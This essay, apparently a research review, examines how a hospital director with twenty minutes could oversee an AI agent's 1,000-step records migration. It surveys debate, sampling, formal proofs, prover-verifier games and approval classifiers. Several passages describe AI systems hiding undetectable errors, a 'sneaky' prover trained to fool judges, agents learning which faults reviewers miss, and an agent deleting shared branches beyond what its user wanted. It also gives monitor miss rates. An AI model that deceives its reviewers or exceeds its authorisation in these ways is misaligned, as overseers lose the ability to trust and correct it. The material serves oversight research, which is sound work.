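In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont model a firm where people get faster at handling a kind of information they see often, but need time to absorb what colleagues send them. Working together is worthwhile when specialising saves more time than the communication takes. By this reasoning the hospital should give all the drug-related steps to pharmacists, who would check them faster than other staff and probably better. But whoever checked step 702 would then be less likely to have read step 640.

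### Ten minutes each

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes Ought's test of factored cognition with 103 volunteer programmers in autumn 2018. They worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of math problems that people solve by writing code. Each player had ten minutes on a puzzle before passing the notes and code to someone who had not seen the puzzle.

The players spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Each puzzle got an average of 72 minutes in the relay, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Forty-one players took turns on the puzzle with the longest chain and failed, probably because one line of code was wrong and nobody found it in their ten-minute turn.

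Goldhaber and Evans do not claim that relays must be slow. The players had no practice dividing up work, most puzzles had only a short chain of players, and nobody carefully compared relays with people working alone.

One player later described needing all ten minutes to read a ten-page document of earlier attempts. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next job that required no understanding of the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

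The hospital's checkers would also need background, such as which systems the wards use and what the migration is for. Suppose briefing each checker takes thirty minutes.

| Checkers | Minutes until they finish | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,030 | 34 |
| 50 | 70 | 58 |
| 200 | 40 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 533 |

However many people the hospital adds, the check cannot take less time than the briefing. With 1,000 checkers, briefings make up 94% of the work. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of an AI are easier to organise than people, since the copies have no office politics and need only do slightly better together than one copy does alone. Each copy of a current model could also read the whole plan as background, which staff could not do in the time available.

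### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell a sound argument from an unsound one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought counted the main claim as true only if the judges found every step likely.

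When the judges saw only the main claim, they had to guess, and they were right about 20 of 51 claims. Ought also combined their judgements of separate steps, with an average of four steps to an argument. This method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were correct. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judgements after seeing the data, and accuracy under three other rules ranged from 55% to 67%. The judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false.

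If the claims had been plans and the director's payoffs applied, she would have gained 10 from the ten good plans and lost 10 on the one bad plan. Her total would have been zero, the same as if she had refused every plan unread. One more or one fewer mistake would change this result a lot, so it is better evidence about the stakes than about the method.

Under a more lenient rule, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, the judges missed that the argument lacked a key piece of evidence. An omission is hard to notice for someone checking a single step, and in this experiment the second expert could object only by quoting the review, which made it hard to point out that something was missing.

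Other mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the critic meant that they were immature adults, and the evidence for this was scattered through the review.

Ought's rule of rejecting an argument if any step fails also becomes impractical as arguments get longer. Suppose the hospital's checkers wrongly object to 1% of sound steps. A flawless plan of 1,000 steps would get through without an objection about one time in 23,000. The director would have to weigh roughly ten mistaken objections to every such plan, and at two minutes each they would use up her whole attention budget.

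### AI models as the checkers

Several tests in 2026 used AI models as the checkers. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that rated an answer as a whole with judges that split the text into separate claims. The judges had to decide whether an answer covered everything in a reference answer. Splitting the answer and checking each claim was the weakest method on two sets of questions, though it did well on a set about common misconceptions. On one of the two sets where it was weakest, the best method was to split the reference and look for each of its points in the answer.

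A likely reason is that a list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out. Giving each checker one step of the hospital's plan has the same weakness. The hospital could instead give each checker a requirement, such as "every allergy entry is compared with the old record while the old record still exists", and ask where the plan meets it. A checker with that requirement would probably find the fault, provided somebody had thought to write the requirement down.

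*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports tests in which AI judges often picked a side on a claim when they should have labelled the evidence conflicting. When the same judges first listed the evidence for and against, they corrected 88 of these 193 mistakes. Some judges also began to label evidence conflicting when it wasn't, so part of the improvement came from a general shift towards that label.

How the system combines the partial judgements also matters. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) found that split judgements did not help when the system added them into one score, but did help when it used them to sort cases into groups. Similarly, a director who receives an average score of 9 out of 10 from twenty departments could miss that one of them gave a zero.

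Splitting the check seems most useful when each part is a plain fact and a program combines them. In *FormalJudge* (2026), small AI models extracted single facts from the records of an agent's work, and a logic program combined them to decide whether the agent had deceived its user. The test used 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger, and FormalJudge's advantage over the best of them widened.

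This suggests a way to avoid having people check all half a million pairs. A simple program can search the pairs for deletions that come too early, but it needs a record of what each step does, and the agent's own record may contain the agent's mistakes. The checkers could write the record instead, noting which data each step needs and which data it destroys. That would take 2,000 answers, or about 33 hours of work at a minute each. If the checkers work independently of the agent, their record is less likely to contain the same mistakes.

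Without such a program, the prospects get worse as AI improves. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate and finding hidden faults in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate worked best, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen model got stronger.

All these judges were AI models, so the results are weak evidence about what the hospital's staff could do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still lists the question of which tasks people can usefully decompose as open.

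### Harm that no single step contains

Some faults don't show up in any single step of a plan. If 120 steps each take five minutes of a ward's time in the same week, each checker will approve their five minutes, and the ward will lose ten hours. A program can add up minutes, but some judgements can't be made by adding up the parts. In one of Ought's film reviews, no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, although the whole paragraph was clearly favourable.

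Correct findings can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an AI is safe but all rest on the same unstated assumption. Anyone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose each of its twenty departments has a 5% chance of losing records. If the risks were independent, the chance that ten or more departments lost records together would be about one in 90 million. If the 5% is instead the chance that a backup shared by all twenty fails, each department's risk is still 5%, but so is the chance that all twenty lose records at once.

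Christiano and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to split a plan by question instead of by step. In their example of judging a design for a city's transit system, the first questions are how useful the system would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong. A narrower question, further down, is which groups of passengers the design would serve badly. The hospital could similarly ask one checker to follow a single patient through the week of the migration, and another to list everything that depends on the backup.

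Somebody still has to weigh the answers, and Christiano and colleagues accept that this takes value judgements. Bowkis and colleagues add that many of the smaller questions will need judgement too. They think splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but how often that is true of alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

### A flaw that nobody can find

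In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more fundamental problem. They had been testing a form of debate in which one person defends the right answer to a question, often from physics, and another defends a wrong one. Both break their arguments into smaller claims, and a judge rules on the small part where they disagree. They found that the dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The opponent knew the conclusion was false but could not point to the faulty step.

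A similar gap exists in arithmetic, where a computer can prove that a very large number is not prime without being able to find any of its factors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem formally. Somebody splits a question into parts and answers each one. Exactly one answer is wrong, but finding it would take more computing power than either side has.

The judge cannot solve this problem by distrusting every long argument, because an honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one. In both cases, one side claims there is an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge examines turns out to be true. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on this checking only when the argument is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws. They believe such arguments are not available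 for many important decisions.

An honest agent has no reason to hide an error in this way, but its plan could still contain a hidden error by accident or because of its training. Bowkis and colleagues expect that if developers train AI on human approval, the remaining mistakes will be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. If 1,000 checkers found nothing wrong with a plan from an AI trained this way, the director would have much weaker evidence that the plan is sound than 1,000 checks would normally provide.

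*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a remedy for hidden errors in debates between AI systems of similar ability. One system, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. The prover gains if it can tell which probabilities are too high or too low. A prover that does not know where its own error lies cannot do this, so hiding the error brings it no advantage.

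However, an honest prover can be sure of winning under this protocol only if its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, for instance because many independent pieces of evidence support it. The claim that the hospital's migration is safe is not robust in this way, because one deletion in the wrong place makes it false even if the other 999 steps are sound.

### Plans that split well

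Checkers can safely divide a plan if each part makes sense without a long briefing and a mistake in one part doesn't affect the others. A hospital's plan to update the contact details of 1,000 suppliers meets both conditions. If a checker misses an error, the hospital has one wrong telephone number and can correct it the next day. A plan to switch every ward to a new system in one night meets neither condition, because each ward's steps depend on the others and the staff cannot easily return to the old system.

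Many plans fall between these, and an agent can often rewrite one so that it is easier to split. Simon's nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact only weakly, are a reasonable model for such a plan. In the hospital's current plan, the records office deletes everything at step 640 and other departments check their data afterwards. If each department instead kept its own old records until it had checked the new ones, the single deletion would become twenty, each next to the check it depends on. A pharmacist reading fifty steps could then notice if two of them were in the wrong order.

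## Can checking a small part catch a bad plan?

The director can read fifty of the hospital plan's 1,000 steps in her twenty minutes. If she picks them at random and the plan contains fifty bad steps, she has about a 93% chance of reading at least one of them. If the plan contains just one bad step, her chance of reading it is 5%. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch a plan with faults throughout, but it will usually miss a single fatal step.

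| Bad steps among 1,000 | Chance that 50 random steps include at least one | Reading time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 | 10% | 5 hours 11 minutes |
| 10 | 40% | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 50 | 93% | 23 minutes |
| 100 | over 99% | 12 minutes |

If the share of bad steps stays the same, a plan's length hardly affects how many steps a reviewer must read to find one. In a plan of a million steps, 5% of them bad, she would need to read only 59 random steps for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. But if she reads 50 random steps of a 1,000-step plan and finds nothing wrong, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that the plan has fewer than 57 bad steps.

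These figures assume that she recognises every bad step she reads. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of catching a plan with fifty bad steps drops from 93% to about 72%. Step 640 would be even harder to recognise as bad, because she would also have to read step 702.

The director also has to draw the sample after the agent has submitted the plan. An agent that knew which fifty steps she would read could take care over those and neglect the rest.

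Financial auditors often examine every item above a certain value and sample the rest. The director could similarly read every irreversible step first, then sample the others. If thirty steps were irreversible, she would finish them in twelve minutes and have time for twenty random steps. She would certainly read step 640, though she might still not see what was wrong with it.

### Penalties and rejection

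Random checks can also change what a planner does. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. A small chance of a heavy penalty can then deter people as effectively as a large chance of a light one, with fewer inspectors.

Suppose a planner gains 1 from each step it skimps on if the director finds none of them, and incurs a penalty if she finds any. With one such step and a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty must be at least 19 to cancel the expected gain, because 0.95 × 1 equals 0.05 × 19. A penalty of 4 is enough to make skimping on fifty steps unprofitable, but the planner would then do best by skimping on about fifteen. The plan would have fewer bad steps, and the director would be less likely to find one.

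The reviewer's heaviest penalty is to reject the whole plan. If she only corrected the bad steps she found, a planner that had skimped on fifty steps would get away with about 95% of them. If she rejected the plan after finding even one bad step, the planner would get away with all fifty only 7% of the time.

Audits change behaviour in practice, though not completely. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what they had actually cost. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, missing spending fell by eight percentage points. A good deal of money still went missing, and officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to relatives, which the auditors were less likely to punish.

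Rejecting a plan can also hurt the hospital. If the director wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, and one objection is enough to reject a plan, she will reject about two in five flawless plans after reading fifty steps of each. She could reject plans only for serious faults, but then she would have to judge seriousness in the same twenty minutes. The threat of rejection is also weak if the agent's developers know that the hospital must leave its old system and has no other plan.

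A penalty also doesn't deter a mistake that the planner doesn't know it has made, and the deletion at step 640 was probably such a mistake. A penalty could help indirectly if developers used rejections in training, since an agent might learn to check its plans more carefully before submitting them. But it might also learn which faults reviewers tend to miss.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

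Sampling a plan's steps gives weak evidence that the whole plan is sound, because one sound step reveals little about the others. For some problems, though, a complete check is quick. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Finding them from their product is practically impossible, but anyone who is given them can multiply them and confirm the answer in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses the example of Sudoku, where a solver may try many numbers but a finished grid takes little effort to check.

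NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that computers can't solve some of these problems quickly. Part of the hospital's plan may be like this. Finding a timetable in which no department goes offline while another depends on it could take a long search, but a program can check a finished timetable almost at once.

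Wei also says that a team may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. That is true of the features a visitor can try, but uploading a photograph doesn't show her whether strangers can read her private messages.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the most complete version of this shortcut. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a claim and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A mathematician who trusts the checking program only has to read the claim and the definitions it relies on, which may take up half a page when the proof takes up fifty pages.

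In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, with a 249-page manuscript and Lean versions of all ten proofs. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof. According to Quartz (2026), none of the ten proofs contained such a gap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the AI produced the mathematical arguments and that company staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions.

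On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released far more, 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems, and that most took an average of three hours of heavy computing. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledged that those without them could contain errors.

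Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians have to read the arguments for the other 58% of results themselves, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that expert review of a major result usually takes months or years. It also reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group has confirmed them.

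A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or interesting. It also proves only the claim as written in Lean, which may differ from the claim mathematicians care about.

### Proofs that need only a glance

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the early 1990s, goes further. Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra, Madhu Sudan and others showed that an author can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols, and the number stays the same however long the proof is.

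An ordinary proof may have one wrong line in 1,000, which a small random sample of lines would usually miss. The rewritten form repeats and cross-references its contents so heavily that any "proof" of a false claim has contradictions in a large share of it, as if one bad step in the hospital's plan had to show up as hundreds. Each check always passes a sound proof and rejects a "proof" of a false claim at least half the time, so a false claim has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty independent checks. Johan Håstad later cut the reading to three bits per check, but his version occasionally rejects a sound proof.

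The method needs a claim in formal language because each check tests an exact rule, such as whether three of the symbols add up to an even number. The sentence "the wards will cope" has no such rule to test. The checker also has to know precisely which claim the proof supports, because the passed checks are meaningless otherwise.

### Nobody has defined "acceptable"

To use a formal proof, the hospital would need an exact statement of what makes a plan acceptable. Some parts are easy to write, such as the rule that no step may delete data that a later step needs. It is much harder to define how much disruption a ward can tolerate, or how long a delay is worth accepting for a spare copy of the records. Whoever wrote those definitions would be making the judgement that the hospital asked its director to make.

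A formal condition can also be wrong without looking wrong. For example, "every allergy entry in the old system has a matching entry in the new one" sounds like what the director wants, but at step 702 it is true whatever the new system contains, because step 640 has already deleted the old records and left no entries to match. An agent could correctly prove the condition even if the allergy records had been lost.

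Exact statements can be long as well. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues described a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The specification is about 4,900 lines long, so reviewing it at the code inspectors' rate of 200 lines an hour would take more than 24 hours. The proof also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

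### Is evaluating easier than generating?

AI researchers disagree about how far these examples apply to ordinary work. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating is easier than generating in many fields. He pointed out that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and that buyers can compare phones they could not build. If he is right, people can hand research to AI systems and spend their time judging the results.

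His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and twelve hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. When two committees judged the same papers, they made the same decision on 77% of them. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, which is close to the conference's usual rate, they would agree on 62.5% even by choosing at random. At that acceptance rate and 77% agreement, each committee would reject about 46% of the papers the other accepted.

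Leike's argument shows that the hospital director could probably judge a plan with less effort than her staff would need to write one, but not that she could do it in twenty minutes. Twelve hours of reviewing is about 1% of the effort of writing a conference paper, but it is 36 times as long as she has. Reviewers are also experts in the paper's field, while she knows little about databases.

Leike himself listed exceptions. Checking a signature is harder than signing, and a plan built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. He also wondered whether evaluating code is easier than writing it if the evaluator isn't allowed to run it. The hospital can at least run a trial on a copy of the records.

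John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Leike's exceptions are close to the normal case. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that a thorough investigation of almost anything in his house, such as the refrigerator, desk or carpet, would reveal flaws he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a flaw that buyers don't see. Leike makes a similar point about nutritional supplements, which few buyers can test, but he treats such products as unusual. Wentworth expects delegation to AI to go wrong in the same way, because people often don't know what they want or what to look at.

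The fault in the hospital's plan fits Wentworth's account well, because the director would probably not think to ask about the order of two steps. A comment under his post connects this problem to formal proof. If an AI gave someone a proof that a certain refrigerator was the best for her, she could not verify it without understanding her own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions were right.

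His argument is weaker once somebody has found the fault. If a database administrator told the director that step 640 deletes what step 702 needs, she could open both steps and confirm it in a minute. Confirming a particular fault is often much easier than checking that a plan has none. Other comments on the post argue that a buyer only has to choose better than she would without help, and that a sensible overseer would give an untrusted AI tasks whose results are easy to verify. The director could similarly refuse plans whose worst steps she cannot check, but she would lose whatever those plans offered.

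Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The essay discusses "pivotal acts", actions by a very capable AI that would change the world enough to remove the danger from other such systems. He argues that people cannot check any AI output that would achieve this and then use it safely. The AI would be useful for the task only because it had worked out things people don't know, so they could not predict everything its plan would do. Similarly, somebody from the thirteenth century could study an air conditioner's design without understanding why the air comes out cold.

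The hospital's plan is not pivotal in this sense. A competent administrator knows the facts it relies on and could trace the effects of each step with enough time, so Yudkowsky's claim does not rule out checking it. The claim would apply more closely if a future agent designed a records system on principles that nobody at the hospital understood. The staff could still test that system on a copy of the records, but Yudkowsky would answer that a sufficiently capable AI could behave well in the test in order to pass.

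Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verifying is much easier than generating in nearly every field of research and development. He stated this view briefly, and most of the experience behind it comes from work that nobody designed to deceive its reviewers. Machine-checked proofs support him in one respect, since a mathematician can safely accept a proof that she could not have found and does not understand. But those proofs are about numbers or shapes, while Yudkowsky is concerned with plans whose effects depend on the outside world, where no theorem covers everything that could happen.

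Leike is more optimistic now than he was in 2022. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, he says researchers can still read and understand what their models produce. He expects this to hold for an AI that does alignment research at a human level, because the work is in the researchers' own field. But he also reports little progress in 2025 on supervising what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success. Approving the hospital's migration is a fuzzy task outside the director's field.

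### Training an AI to be easy to check

Developers can also try to make the AI's work easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

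The researchers tried this because, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging a model's solutions when it was trained only to get the right answer. With the game, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, even though the training had used only the small verifier. That is encouraging for a director with twenty minutes. But they became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training also produced a model that was better at fooling them. Unlike the researchers, the director would not know which role her agent was playing.

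Models trained in this way also solved fewer problems than models trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid it. One model first learns to solve problems as accurately as possible. A second model, the translator, then learns to rewrite the solutions so that they are easier to check, without changing the answers. The solutions became easier to follow and accuracy did not fall, but the researchers judged the improvement in clarity by inspection and left tests with human readers for later. Another follow-up, *Neural Interactive Proofs*, describes theoretical limitations in the version of the game that Kirchner and colleagues used.

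A translator for plans would help the hospital. It could keep every step of the migration and move each deletion next to the check that depends on it, so that someone reading a single page could see the conflict. To train one in the same way, developers would need many plans already known to be good or bad. Grade-school mathematics comes with an answer key, and Kirchner and colleagues left problems with few or no known answers to future research. Developers could create plans known to be bad by planting faults in sound ones, but the translator would then learn to expose the kinds of fault they had thought of planting.

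## Can the principal approve goals and limits instead of every step?

The director could approve the goal of the migration, set limits on how the agent carries it out, look closely at the few steps that nobody can reverse, and let the agent run the rest of the 1,000 steps. The goal might be that every patient's record is complete and readable in the new system. The limits might be a budget, a maximum of four hours offline for any department, and a rule that no patient data leaves the hospital. She could read the goal and limits in under a minute.

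Suppose twelve of the 1,000 steps are irreversible. If she reviewed only those, she would have 100 seconds for each, compared with 1.2 seconds if she reviewed all 1,000. Reading a 100-word step takes 24 seconds, which leaves 76 seconds to think about it or open a related step. But she would not review an irreversible step that was missing from the list. If the sorting finds each irreversible step 95% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance that all twelve reach her is only 54%.

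### Signing once for a whole job

Some systems already work this way. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory, where an AI agent designs experiments and runs them on an instrument. Before a series of experiments starts, a scientist sees a card with the objective, the samples the agent may use, the number of runs it may make and the method. After the scientist approves the card, the agent works without asking again, and software checks every run against the approved terms. If the scientist refuses, the experiments don't run, and the agent can revise its proposal.

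A program can enforce the laboratory's limits because it can count samples and runs. The hospital could likewise enforce its budget and its ban on sending data outside by withholding the permissions the agent would need to break them. A limit that is only written in the agent's instructions is weaker, because the agent decides for itself whether it is complying.

Other systems ask for approval of the plan and ask again at a later stage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that submits its plan for approval and later submits the finished code. The reviewer can then judge a result instead of a forecast. The hospital could approve the migration of one ward, compare that ward's new records with the old ones, and only then approve the rest.

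Approving a plan in stages still takes attention, however. If the director spent twenty minutes on each of twenty departments, that would take 400 minutes, as long as reading the whole plan at 250 words a minute. She saves time only if she can learn enough about the other departments from the first few. Late approval also can't prevent damage that a step has already done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

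### Do people notice a flawed plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* tested how well people judge an agent's plans for everyday tasks. Its 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six tasks in a simulation: a currency trade, a credit card payment, a television repair, an alarm, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote the plans, and three of the six had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both and some could do neither.

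Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. On average, about 87% of those who could not edit the plans trusted them, whether the plans were flawed or sound. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step, so the agent made only one of them, and the task failed every time for participants who could not edit the plan. The flawed plan for the credit card payment still led to the right result more than 70% of the time, so trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake.

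Editing improved the currency plan but made the three sound plans worse, and average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Correcting the agent as it worked helped most with the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6% to 23%. The plan for that trip was sound, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. Reviewing the plan could not have caught that error, because it appeared only when the agent carried out the plan.

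The participants were not spending their own money, and today's models write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Better plans contain fewer flaws, but the remaining flaws may be just as plausible.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets people and agents plan together. The agent writes a short plan, and the user edits and accepts it. If the agent later needs a new plan, it asks for approval again. The median plan had two steps across three sets of test tasks, so the results provide little evidence about plans with 1,000 steps.

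In one test of Magentic-UI, another AI model played the user. When that model had a human-written solution to each task, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 52%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Not all of the gain came from guiding the agent, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had produced none.

Twelve people then tried the prototype. They often edited plans, usually to add a preference, such as where to shop or what to include, rather than to fix a mistake. Some wanted the agent to ask more questions at the start, such as what their budget was. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust the answer anyway. This is weak evidence because the group was small and new to the system, but it fits the larger experiment. People seem better at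 saying what they want than at finding the flaw in a plausible method, which is a reason to ask the director for goals and limits.

Later studies found similar problems among software developers. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), several developers relied on an agent's plan even when they reviewed its finished work. One hidden defect in *Looks Fine to Me* was that a program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have revealed this defect, and some participants who saw evidence of it still failed to fix it.

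### Sorting steps by whether anyone can undo them

Magentic-UI's developers also label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it first. Scrolling down a page never is, so it runs without approval. Clicking a button might be, so an AI model decides each time whether to ask the user. Several participants found it excessive to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, but they wanted to approve payments and emails.

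Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a plan of 1,000 steps would have about eight. But Claude judged each action from its context alone, without seeing the customers' wider systems. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where developers routinely keep old versions of their work, and a plan that moves patient records could contain many more irreversible steps.

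Whoever sorts the hospital's steps has to know each step's context as well as what it does. The deletion in step 640 is irreversible only if no other copy of the old records exists. A file in a recycling folder can be recovered until the folder is automatically emptied. A step that takes the allergy records offline for an hour is easy to reverse, but a doctor might prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient during that hour. A program that sorted steps by their commands would probably flag the deletion but not the outage.

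A cautious sorter would list every doubtful step, but if the list grew from twelve steps to sixty, the director would have only twenty seconds for each, too little time to read it. It would be better to change the plan so that it has fewer irreversible steps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends checkpoints and rollback so that people can undo unwanted effects instead of having to catch every problem beforehand. If the hospital kept an untouched copy of the old records, step 640 would become a deletion that could be undone. Without the copy, the director's list would still have to mention that step 702 needs the records that step 640 deletes.

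### Automatic checks that block or escalate

A system can also check each action as the agent works and involve a person only when something looks wrong. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical reasons to ask a person, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier can approve or block actions in the user's place.

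Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check, as do actions covered by certain narrow rules that the user has set.
- Edits to files inside the user's project also run without a check, because the user can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions.
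- Everything else goes to the classifier, including typed commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier is an AI model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might sway it. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at length about the actions it flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

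In one example adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on shared code). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague and it could not be undone.

On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block about four steps of the hospital's plan. But the two stages also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

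That weakness matters for an approved plan because auto mode checks whether the agent is doing something its user did not authorise, and the director would have authorised step 640 by signing the plan that contains it. The check protects her mainly against an agent that departs from the plan. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise switch off all permission checks. It says the mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and a hospital's patient records would surely count.

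### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy is the one in which experienced users of Claude Code approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. The share of sessions that ran without any approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with about 750 sessions behind them. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops or someone stops it.)

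Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

The figures are consistent with that reading but don't prove it. Some interruptions had nothing to do with oversight. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more help. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may come from users changing a setting. Anthropic sells the product whose users it studied, and it notes that software is unusually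 easy to test before release.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed look less closely at the approval requests they do receive. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most could not easily find what they had missed later.

The agents also pause on their own. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to ask for approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

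Interrupting an agent suits tasks that take minutes and leave the old version intact. In the hospital's case, someone would have to be watching when the agent reached step 640 and know within seconds that the deletion was premature.

### How wide should the limits be?

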